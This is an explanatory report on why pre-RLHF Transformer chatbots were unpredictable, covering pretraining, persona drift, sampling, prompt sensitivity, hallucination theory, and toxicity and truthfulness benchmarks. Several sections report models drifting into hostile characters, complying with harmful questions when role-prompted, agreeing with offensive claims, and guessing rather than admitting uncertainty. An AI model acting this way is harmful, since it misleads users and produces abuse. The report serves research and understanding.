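# Why early Transformer chatbots were unpredictable, and how reinforcement learning from human feedback changed their commercial viability

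## Language models, chatbots and the question at issue

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a written conversation. The chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use, such as ChatGPT, run on large language models. These are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that learn from existing text to predict how a text will continue. Between 2019 and 2022, several companies built fluent chatbots on such models, but most of those companies withheld, restricted or withdrew them because nobody could predict what they would write. OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and chatbots soon became a mass-market product. People usually attribute the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which paid workers judge a model's replies and further training pushes the model toward replies that score well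 by those judgments. The question at issue is how much of the change RLHF explains.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and the like. Its designers fix the list of possible tokens beforehand. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token on the list. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as

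$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n),$$

where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ are the tokens so far (the context) and $w_{n+1}$ is the next one. After "The capital of France is" a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". After "My sister works as a" it has to spread the probability over a great many occupations, and much of ordinary conversation is like the sister. Meena, a Google chatbot of 2020, chose from a list of about 8,000 tokens. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, reported that its best version had a perplexity of 10.2 on test conversations. Roughly, the model was as uncertain at each step as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

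Nearly all of these models use the same neural network design, the Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translating between languages. The dominant networks before it processed a sentence one position at a time. Each step had to wait for the previous one to finish, and information about an early word had to pass through every step in between to reach a late one. A Transformer instead uses an operation called attention, which links positions in a text directly, however far apart they are, and computes how much weight to give each link. Much of the computation can also run in parallel during training. The larger of the paper's two translation models trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. This design made it practical to train on far more text, which engineers did over the next few years.

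Most of a language model's training text is used in pretraining, the long first stage. Engineers run the model over a very large body of writing and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the answers, because the text already contains them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60 percent of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the public web, 22 percent from a more selective collection of web pages, 16 percent from books and 3 percent from English Wikipedia. A model at this stage is called a base model. It has been trained to predict the next token of existing text, but not in how to behave. Its training text includes patient explanations, but also abuse, fiction,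 sales copy and errors, and predicting any of these well counts as success in pretraining.

To produce text, software picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, runs the model again and repeats. This process, called sampling, means that the same message can bring different replies. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that plays twenty questions and has to "think of" an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because no object was fixed at the start. Google made use of this variety in the pretrained version of LaMDA, which drew sixteen candidate replies to each message and kept the one with the best score for probability and length (Thoppilan, De Freitas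 and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*).

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues put the usual size of this set at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They contrast fine-tuning with prompting, where the user types an instruction or a few worked examples into the context and the parameters don't change. A prompt works only while it remains in the context, which for GPT-3 meant the last 2,048 tokens.

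Two kinds of fine-tuning matter to the history of chatbots. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies, usually written by paid workers called labelers. In RLHF, the model writes the replies itself, and a second model, fitted to labelers' judgments, scores them. People sometimes use "RLHF" to mean both methods. The narrow sense is more useful for judging how much each method contributed, since a company can use SFT without RLHF.

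### A chatbot as a transcript to continue

A base model continues documents and is not specifically built to answer anyone. Given only a question, it may well produce more questions, as on an exam paper. A user can get a conversation out of it by writing the document as a transcript.

In the procedure Shanahan and colleagues describe, the maker writes an opening that the user never sees, which sets the scene and usually includes sample dialogue. When the user sends a message, software adds it to the transcript under the user's label, then adds the chatbot's label, and the model continues from there. The software strips out the labels, shows the user what remains, and keeps the whole transcript as context for the next turn.

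*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes invented but realistic examples of the prompts OpenAI's customers sent to GPT-3. One begins "The following is a conversation with an AI assistant" and describes the assistant as helpful, creative, clever and very friendly. The human and the AI exchange greetings, the human mentions feeling down, and the text stops just after the label for the AI's next turn. Another introduces Steven, who likes Netflix and hasn't left his home in two weeks, and starts a chat between him and a friend. In both cases, the model's task is to continue the text. The word "helpful" in the first prompt describes a character, and the model's reply will be helpful only to the extent that a transcript with that opening would plausibly continue that way.

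The other route is to pretrain on conversations in the first place. For Microsoft's DialoGPT, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, took 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit, joined the turns of each into one long text, and trained the model on them as on any other text. If the conversation so far is $S = x_1, \ldots, x_m$ and the reply is $T = x_{m+1}, \ldots, x_N$, the probability of the reply is

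$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}),$$

the product of the probabilities of its tokens, one after another. The formula has no term for whether the reply is true or kind. Meena, which learned from 40 billion words of social media conversation, had the same objective. Both count as base models, although their text was narrower than GPT-3's.

The main events, in order:

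- June 2017: Vaswani and colleagues publish the Transformer.
- November 2019: Microsoft researchers publish DialoGPT, but hold back the code that generates replies because of "occasional toxic outputs".
- January 2020: Google researchers describe Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters.
- May 2020: OpenAI researchers describe GPT-3.
- May 2021: Google announces LaMDA. A paper the following January gives its size as up to 137 billion parameters.
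- March 2022: OpenAI researchers describe InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Late 2026: ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Google's rival Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, by the count in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*.

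Microsoft's chatbot Tay does not belong on lists of early Transformer chatbots, though it often heads them. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, more than a year before the Transformer, and took it down within 16 hours, after users had got it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from the people who talked to it, and many of its worst posts came from users who told it to repeat after them. The parameters of a chatbot like Meena stay fixed during a conversation, so Tay is poor evidence about how the later systems fail. Tay matters because companies remembered it as a precedent. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later said it had greatly influenced how the company approaches AI.

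### What "unpredictable" and "commercially viable" mean

In ordinary use, "unpredictable" and "commercially viable" are too vague to test. This report calls a chatbot unpredictable if its maker cannot say in advance how often, or on what inputs, it will reply unacceptably. What counts as unacceptable depends on the maker and the use, but it may include abuse, dangerous advice or hallucinations, which are made-up statements presented as fact. A maker who knows the failure rate can budget for failures, and one who knows which inputs cause them can block those inputs.

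A chatbot that samples its words at random may still be predictable in this sense, if its maker has measured how often it goes wrong. One that always takes the most probable token gives a fixed reply to any given message, but it may be unpredictable because nobody can try every message beforehand. Training might also lower a chatbot's failure rate without making that rate known.

In this report, a chatbot is commercially viable if people will use it or pay for it and its failures cost the maker less than it brings in. Losses from failures include damages, refunds, lost customers and embarrassment serious enough to make a company withdraw the product. They exclude computing costs, which can make even a chatbot that behaves perfectly unprofitable.

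A chatbot needs more than predictability to be commercially viable. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a deliberately trivial program, GenericBot, that replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to everything else. It is completely predictable, but it is hard to imagine anyone paying for it. Human judges labeled 70 percent of GenericBot's replies sensible, compared with 62 percent of DialoGPT's, but they labeled none of GenericBot's replies specific to the conversation.

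### One story, three questions

Shanahan and colleagues write that a chatbot consisting of a base model and a prompt is liable to produce toxic, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable text. They say that reinforcement learning, with feedback from people or from another model, can mitigate this, and that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT use these techniques extensively. Their account is more careful than the popular one, in which OpenAI used RLHF to make a fluent but unpredictable base model fit to sell. They do not claim that RLHF was the only method that would have worked, or that it solved the problem completely.

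Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI released the first InstructGPT model to customers in beta in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. That model had supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations but no RLHF. At Google, Thoppilan and colleagues found that making LaMDA bigger improved the quality of its conversation but did much less for safety and factual grounding. They improved both by fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels, filtering out unsafe replies and letting the model consult outside sources, none of which was RLHF in the narrow sense.

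The popular account combines three questions. The first is whether RLHF makes unacceptable replies rarer and lets the maker say how rare they are. The second is why ChatGPT sold, which may have had nothing to do with safety. People may have taken to it because it followed instructions, or because it was free and opened in a web browser. The third is whether RLHF reduced the maker's legal liability. A lower failure rate does not settle that, because courts judge individual cases. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million did serious harm, there would still be 1,200 such cases every week.

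No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. Theory can explain why next-token training leaves room for bad replies, but not how often they occur. Laboratory tests measure how often, but only on prompts the testers chose, which may differ from what the public types. Companies' decisions about their early chatbots show how insiders with money at stake judged the risk, though a company may also hold a product back because it costs too much to run or competes with something it already sells.

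The best evidence of the effect of RLHF itself is a controlled comparison, in which researchers train copies of one base model in different ways and give each the same prompts. These comparisons usually measure raters' preferences or test scores, not revenue. Product launches provide data on use and revenue, but a launch changes the model, price, interface and publicity together, so nobody can isolate the effect of RLHF. A failure after launch shows that the training did not rule it out, but it shows little more without a count of the conversations that went well. Court cases and regulators' orders are slow and bear mainly on liability. When the parties settle, no judge rules on whether the maker's training would have counted in its favor.

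## Theory: why a next-word predictor makes an unpredictable chatbot

### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining, engineers adjust a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the following sum as large as possible over the training text $w_1, \ldots, w_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The term is zero if that probability was 1, about −0.7 if it was one half, and about −4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The model's score therefore falls sharply when it gives a near-zero probability to a token that then appears.

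A model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that after a certain kind of heated exchange, 90 percent of the training documents continue with a civil reply and 10 percent with an insult. A model that gives the insult a probability of $q$ scores $0.9\log(1-q) + 0.1\log q$ on average, which is highest at $q = 0.1$. Lowering the insult's probability to 1 percent would reduce the average score from −0.33 to −0.47, so pretraining penalizes a model for being more polite than its training text.

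Ouyang and colleagues contrast this objective with the one customers have in mind, "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". The two overlap a good deal. For example, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model can't predict the worked solution to 347 × 28 without learning something about multiplication. But a good predictor of text can still be a bad partner in conversation in at least five ways, and they don't all have the same remedy.

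### The model continues a document

Ouyang and colleagues print several of GPT-3's outputs. One prompt was a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts in French, about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, a young man who has an adventure in a distant age, and a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. Another prompt contained a short program for computing binomial coefficients and a question about the purpose of the list C in it. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, beginning with "to store the value of C[0]", and stopped without choosing one.

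Both outputs are reasonable predictions. A web page with one writing exercise on it often has several, and a question about a snippet of code looks like part of an exam. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behavior, but they did not pick among the outputs. They add that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so a customer could not predict whether it would answer on a given try.

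This problem is the easiest of the five to treat without further training, because the developer can place sample conversations before the user's first message. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with fourteen helpful conversations, as Marks and colleagues describe. Ouyang and colleagues concede that some of their examples understate GPT-3's ability, since they had not prompted it to answer questions. The problem probably made base models more tiresome than dangerous, since a page of story prompts is useless but harmless.

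### Nothing fixes who is speaking

A transcript needs speakers, and a base model has no identity of its own to supply. The maker's opening describes the chatbot in a few sentences, which a great many characters would fit. Shanahan and colleagues think of the model as keeping all of them in play at once, in a distribution that narrows as the conversation goes on. One way to write this is

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{context})\, P(\text{reply} \mid c, \text{context}),$$

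where $c$ runs over possible characters. The formula describes how the chatbot behaves, and the network need not contain any such list.

Each new line of the transcript changes the weights in this sum. In an example with invented numbers, the opening makes a helpful character 99 percent likely and a hostile one 1 percent likely. The hostile character would produce a particular sneering reply half the time, and the helpful one would produce it one time in a hundred. If the software happens to draw that reply, the reply becomes part of the context, and by Bayes' rule the hostile character is now 34 percent likely. The next reply is then much more likely to be hostile.

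The user's messages have the same kind of effect. Shanahan and colleagues explain that the conversation can extend or overwrite the chatbot's short starting description, so a user may lead it, deliberately or not, into a part that its designers never intended. The chatbot can draw such parts from its training text, which includes many novels and films about rejected lovers and much science fiction about AI systems that turn on people to protect themselves.

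Some early chatbots lost track of which speaker they were. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned Facebook's BlenderBot, a Transformer chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters and no RLHF, on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. They gave it a named character to play, and crowdworkers who chatted with it judged that it mistook its identity in 6.45 percent of its replies. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot playing a guest in a barn meets a thief and says, "I am your thief!" Giving the chatbot more memory did not reduce these errors. The first version could take in only the last 128 tokens, so it soon lost its own description, but a version that could take in 1,024 tokens, enough for the whole description and conversation, did slightly worse, at 7.35 percent.

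*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for characters inside the network. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it wrote as, say, an evil character, and again while it wrote in the opposite manner. They averaged each set of recordings and subtracted one average from the other to get a list of numbers called a persona vector. Adding this vector to the network's activity as the model writes makes the text more evil. The model was OLMo-3-7B, whose makers published snapshots from throughout its pretraining. Vectors for evil and some other traits already worked after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and vectors from early snapshots still worked on the finished chat model. Training after pretraining weakened most of these traits but did not erase them. This suggests that a user who brings out a hostile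 character is eliciting something the model learned in pretraining.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three chat models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity across the roles. The roles differed mainly along one axis, with bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' ordinary assistant manner lay close to the consultants. The base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, had nearly the same pattern, so the later training had not created it. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or drafts, but drifted away from it when the simulated user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Deliberate prompting had a much larger effect. When told to play a character likely to comply, the models gave harmful replies to between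 65.3 and 88.5 percent of test questions, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when given the question alone.

All three models had already been trained extensively as assistants, and Lu and colleagues conclude that such training ties a model only loosely to the assistant character. The experiment is less direct evidence about Meena or GPT-3, which had no such training. Marks and colleagues build on findings like these to propose a general theory that pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training mostly selects and refines one of them. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

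### The reply is a random draw

Even when the character is settled, sampling leaves the reply open. Shanahan and colleagues picture the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. Meena's perplexity of about ten is roughly like having ten equally likely choices at each step, which would allow $10^{20}$ different 20-token replies. Nearly all of this variety is harmless, and some of it makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to, but rare replies are hard to find in testing. If a message brings an unacceptable reply 0.5 percent of the time, a tester who sends it 100 times has a 61 percent chance of never seeing one. Even for this one message, the tester would need about 600 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an unacceptable reply at least once.

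Variation between a model's answers can show that it is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model with most of its probability on one date would have repeated that date, and other researchers use this kind of disagreement to detect made-up answers. A user who asks only once gets one confidently stated date and doesn't see the disagreement.

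Engineers can turn the randomness down. The usual control is a number called the temperature, $T$, which replaces each token's probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. At $T = 0.5$, odds of 99 to 1 between two tokens become 9,801 to 1, and as $T$ approaches zero the software always takes the most probable token. This eliminates rare continuations, but if the resulting reply is bad, every user who sends that message will get it. Fixing the reply to each message also has limited benefit because users rarely send exactly the same message.

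### Small changes of wording change the reply

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much changing a prompt's layout, but not its meaning, affects a model's accuracy. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they varied only formatting details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. In the worst case, two equivalent layouts gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B accuracies 76 percentage points apart. But the median difference between the best and worst of ten random layouts, across the models and tasks, was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the LLaMA-2 models consistently showed gaps of at least 15 points.

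Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an even smaller change in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. Prompts often include a few worked examples, and the researchers varied only the character that separates them. Across the 30 characters they tried, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by 18 to 29 points for three open models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79 percent with "@" as the separator and 33 percent with "?".

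Some sensitivity to wording follows from the pretraining objective, because wording is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. A question in careful prose and the same question in misspelled lower case appear in different parts of the web, and different replies tend to follow them. But this can't explain all of the sensitivity. If layout mattered only as evidence about the document, largely the same layouts should work well for models trained on similar text, but Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models in how well each layout worked.

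*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and analyzes it with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in a function's output by multiplying the change in its input by the function's slope. On this view, how much the output differs between two prompts depends on how far apart they are as inputs to the network, and prompts with the same meaning may be far apart. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites supporting work by Aissi and colleagues, who found that models group prompts internally by shared words more than by shared meaning.

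In Sadrieh's tests on four models, a phrasing was rarely the best or the worst across all questions, so a chatbot's maker could not count on one phrasing to work best everywhere. On average, 54 percent of the variation in results on individual questions came from how a phrasing was paired with a question. The maker also controls only the opening of the prompt, since the public writes the rest.

Given these results, a chatbot's maker can't safely assume that a model that behaves well on a thousand test prompts will also behave well on paraphrases of them, or on the prompts real users write. The experiments all measured correct answers on tests, however, so they don't show that a misplaced comma can make a chatbot abusive.

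### Likely text need not be true

The pretraining objective rewards probable text, and a false sentence can be very probable. Sometimes the training text is wrong, and the model repeats a common misconception. Sometimes the training text is out of date. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on text from before the 2022 football World Cup, which will name France as the champions even though Argentina has since won. And sometimes the model is simply poor. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet.

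Kalai and colleagues prove something less obvious, which is that pretraining leads to falsehoods even if the training text contains no errors at all. Their proof connects writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible errors. Use the model to sort the pile by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly will also write errors, because

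$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. If a model sorts 10 percent of the pile wrongly, then at least 20 percent of its output will be false, minus two corrections. The first correction is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, which have one right date and 364 wrong ones per person. The second, $\delta$, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero because any mismatch lowers the model's score, as it did for the overly polite model.

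The result applies most strongly to arbitrary facts. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can learn them only one at a time. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things you have seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and they stress that the bound does not depend on the Transformer design or the quality of the data. They find no statistical reason why pretraining should lead to hallucination on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic matters such as arithmetic.

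These proofs concern base models and don't show that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a list of stored answers and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would predict text very poorly, so pretraining doesn't produce it. Training after pretraining has a different objective and could, in principle, teach a model to decline to answer.

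"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the survival of hallucinations after this later training to a separate cause, the way models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined use this kind of grading, so companies that tune their models to do well on tests are training them to guess when unsure. The paper proposes that test instructions state a confidence level and deduct points for wrong answers accordingly. If the level is 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises a model's average score only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

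*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) likewise traces hallucinations to pretraining, later training and the moment of use, and adds that reward models can favor answers that merely sound right. A false statement from a finished chatbot may therefore have little to do with next-token prediction.

### From one reply to a whole conversation

Apart from the bound on arbitrary facts, none of these arguments gives a number. A maker has to measure how often a chatbot fails, and the usual measurement is a rate per reply, which can look reassuringly low. Suppose that each reply has a 0.5 percent chance of being unacceptable, for whatever reason. The chance that a 20-turn conversation contains at least one such reply is

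$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5 percent.

This calculation treats the turns as independent, but each reply becomes part of the context for the next. To test this link, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns in which a model played some role and answered an innocent question, then followed each one with harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Users also differ, and someone who is trying to provoke a chatbot will keep trying over several turns.

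This kind of dependence concentrates failures in fewer conversations. If one conversation in a hundred has half its replies unacceptable and the other ninety-nine have none, the average is still 0.5 percent per reply, but only 1 percent of conversations are affected. With that same average, anywhere from 0.5 to 10 percent of 20-turn conversations could contain an unacceptable reply, so a maker cannot determine that share from the rate per reply alone.

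Shuster and colleagues found identity mistakes in 6.45 percent of BlenderBot's replies and 35.1 percent of its conversations. Their percentages imply about eight replies per conversation. By a rough calculation, 41 percent of conversations would have contained a mistake if each reply were independent, so the mistakes clustered slightly. The chatbot also strayed from its character more after the first couple of turns, so testing only its opening replies would have understated the problem.

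### What a larger base model would change

In 2020, a natural response to this unpredictability was to wait for bigger models. At best, a bigger base model's probabilities would exactly match the frequencies in the world's text.

Even an ideal next-word predictor would answer a bare question with more questions whenever documents like that usually continue that way. Ouyang and colleagues begin their paper by saying that making a model larger does not by itself make it do what its user wants. But the ideal model would be very good at recognizing that an answer comes next if the prompt began with a well-written transcript, so a larger model with a careful prompt should greatly reduce this particular problem.

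Better prediction should fix only some of the problems with the characters chatbots play. BlenderBot's guest who claims to be a thief is a prediction error, since hardly any real transcript goes that way, and a better model should make that mistake less often. But sliding into a hostile character after a hostile exchange is often good prediction, and the ideal model would do it more convincingly.

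More training would make a model's answers less random only where the text determines the answer. For example, it will not teach the model what a user's sister does for a living.

In theory, the ideal model would respond to wording that carries information, but it would have no reason to lose 46 points on an exam because of a question mark. Sensitivity to trivial changes should therefore fade as models improve, but most of the research has not found this. Su and colleagues found Llama-3.1-70B no steadier than the 8-billion-parameter version. On one test of common sense, its scores varied by 40 points across separators, compared with 29 for the smaller model. Sclar and colleagues also found that larger size did not remove the effect. Sadrieh cites similar results from Cao and colleagues, whose best and worst prompts for a 70-billion-parameter model were 45 points apart. However, *When Large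 Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were more robust. These results suggest that growth to 70 billion parameters raised average scores without eliminating the sensitivity, though they can't rule out that much larger models would be steadier.

As models improve, they should make fewer errors about well-known facts and fewer errors of skill, such as miscounting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. That improvement came from writing out the reasoning, so making models larger isn't the only way to reduce errors of skill. However, a better predictor reproduces popular misconceptions more faithfully.

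Errors about facts that appear only once in the training text are the hardest to fix. A larger network trained on the same text has no more evidence about an obscure person's birthday than a smaller one. More text would fix some of these errors, but it would also introduce new people who are mentioned only once. The model could avoid the errors by declining to answer, but pretraining will penalize that if people who write about birthdays nearly always give a date.

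## Laboratory tests of chatbots before RLHF

In 2020 and 2021, researchers measured how often base models and early chatbots wrote something unacceptable. Those models are long obsolete, so the results don't describe today's chatbots. They do show how the models available to companies selling chatbots in those years behaved, and how much companies could improve that behavior without RLHF.

### Offending by agreeing

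In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had two models add a reply to each of 2,000 Reddit discussion threads. The models were a 345-million-parameter version of DialoGPT and the full-sized GPT-3, which received a prompt introducing the text as a Reddit conversation. Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked which comments and replies were offensive, meaning toxic, rude or disrespectful toward a person or group. They also marked whether each one agreed or disagreed with the comments before it. The researchers counted a reply as offensive if at least two of the five workers did.

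GPT-3 produced 389 offensive replies (19 percent) and DialoGPT produced 179 (9 percent). Both were less offensive than the Reddit users. But the workers judged about 25 percent of DialoGPT's replies implausible, meaning ungrammatical or out of place, compared with 12.5 percent of GPT-3's.

Ordinary conversation would probably produce fewer offensive replies than this. Half of the threads came from Reddit forums known for toxic content. Offensive comments are rare in a random sample, so the researchers also used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick half of the threads. In those threads, the last comment was probably offensive.

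Most of the offensive replies insulted someone directly, but a chatbot can also offend without using an offensive word. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "I think so", which is harmless by itself but offensive as a reply to a claim that all Black people are violent. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of agreement the yea-sayer effect, and also names it after ELIZA, an early chatbot that reflected users' statements back to them.

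In the Reddit test, both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. They probably learned this from their training text, since Reddit users agreed with 42 percent of the offensive comments and only 13 percent of the safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If so, people who don't agree often leave no reply for a model to learn from, and a model that predicts replies accurately will agree too often.

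Agreement is also hard to catch with the usual safeguard, software that scans replies for toxic language. Sun and colleagues compiled about 11,000 pairs of messages and replies in which even the unsafe replies look harmless out of context. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, caught only 6 percent of the unsafe replies when given the reply alone, and did only slightly better than random guessing when given the message too. A classifier that the researchers trained on similar pairs caught 86 percent, so software of the time could detect the problem if built to do so.

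The crowdworkers in the Reddit test often disagreed about what was offensive. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was 0.42 for offensiveness and 0.22 for whether one comment agreed with another. For the chatbots' replies alone, it was only 0.32 and 0.18, probably because many of the replies made little sense. The crowdworkers' combined verdicts were more reliable, and on 40 threads they closely matched the labels of a careful in-house annotator. Still, a company can't measure its chatbot's failure rate exactly if readers disagree about which replies are failures.

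### Toxic endings to harmless beginnings

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested base models on milder material. The researchers took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, cut each one in half, and gave the first half to five models as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective rated it at least 50 percent likely to be toxic. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87 percent of the toxic prompts and 50 percent of the non-toxic ones. The results for GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor, were about the same.

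One failure in 25 tries is a strict standard. If every non-toxic prompt had the same chance $r$ of bringing a toxic continuation, then

$$1 - (1 - r)^{25} = 0.5,$$

which gives an $r$ of about 2.7 percent. In reality some prompts are much riskier than others, and the average chance must then be higher than this, because a prompt that brings toxic text nearly every time still counts only once.

Also, more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must have been the openings of toxic sentences, for which a toxic ending is a good prediction. The researchers drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about 50,000 of the full sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were. *GLaM* (2021), which reports a test of a Google language model on the same prompts, attributes the fairly high toxicity of the original human endings to this way of choosing sentences.

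The models also produced toxic text with no prompt at all, so the choice of prompts can't fully explain the toxicity. For each of the five models, the worst of 100 unprompted outputs scored above 50 percent on average. Gehman and colleagues traced this to the training text. By Perspective's scores, 4.3 percent of the documents in GPT-2's training set were toxic. Perspective makes mistakes, such as flagging harmless sentences that mention a minority. On 100 of GPT-2's outputs, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the researchers' own judgments.

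### False answers and model size

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true but not as informative. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94 percent of a sample of the questions. GPT-3 did much worse, and its larger versions did worse than its smaller ones:

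| GPT-3 version (parameters) | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of the model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The larger versions gave more informative answers, but most of the added information was false. The tests used a temperature of zero, so random sampling did not cause these false answers.

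The design was somewhat unfair to the largest version. The researchers chose 437 of the questions by testing drafts on that version and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. On the other 380 questions, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 for the smallest version to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, but rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that played no part in choosing the questions, provides better evidence that the overall decline was real. Its share of true answers fell from 44 to 27 percent as model size increased. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

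Theory predicts this for popular misconceptions, but the trend did not continue indefinitely. Lin and colleagues later added results for Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters and more carefully filtered training text. On a multiple-choice version of the test, scores improved again at Gopher's largest sizes, though slowly.

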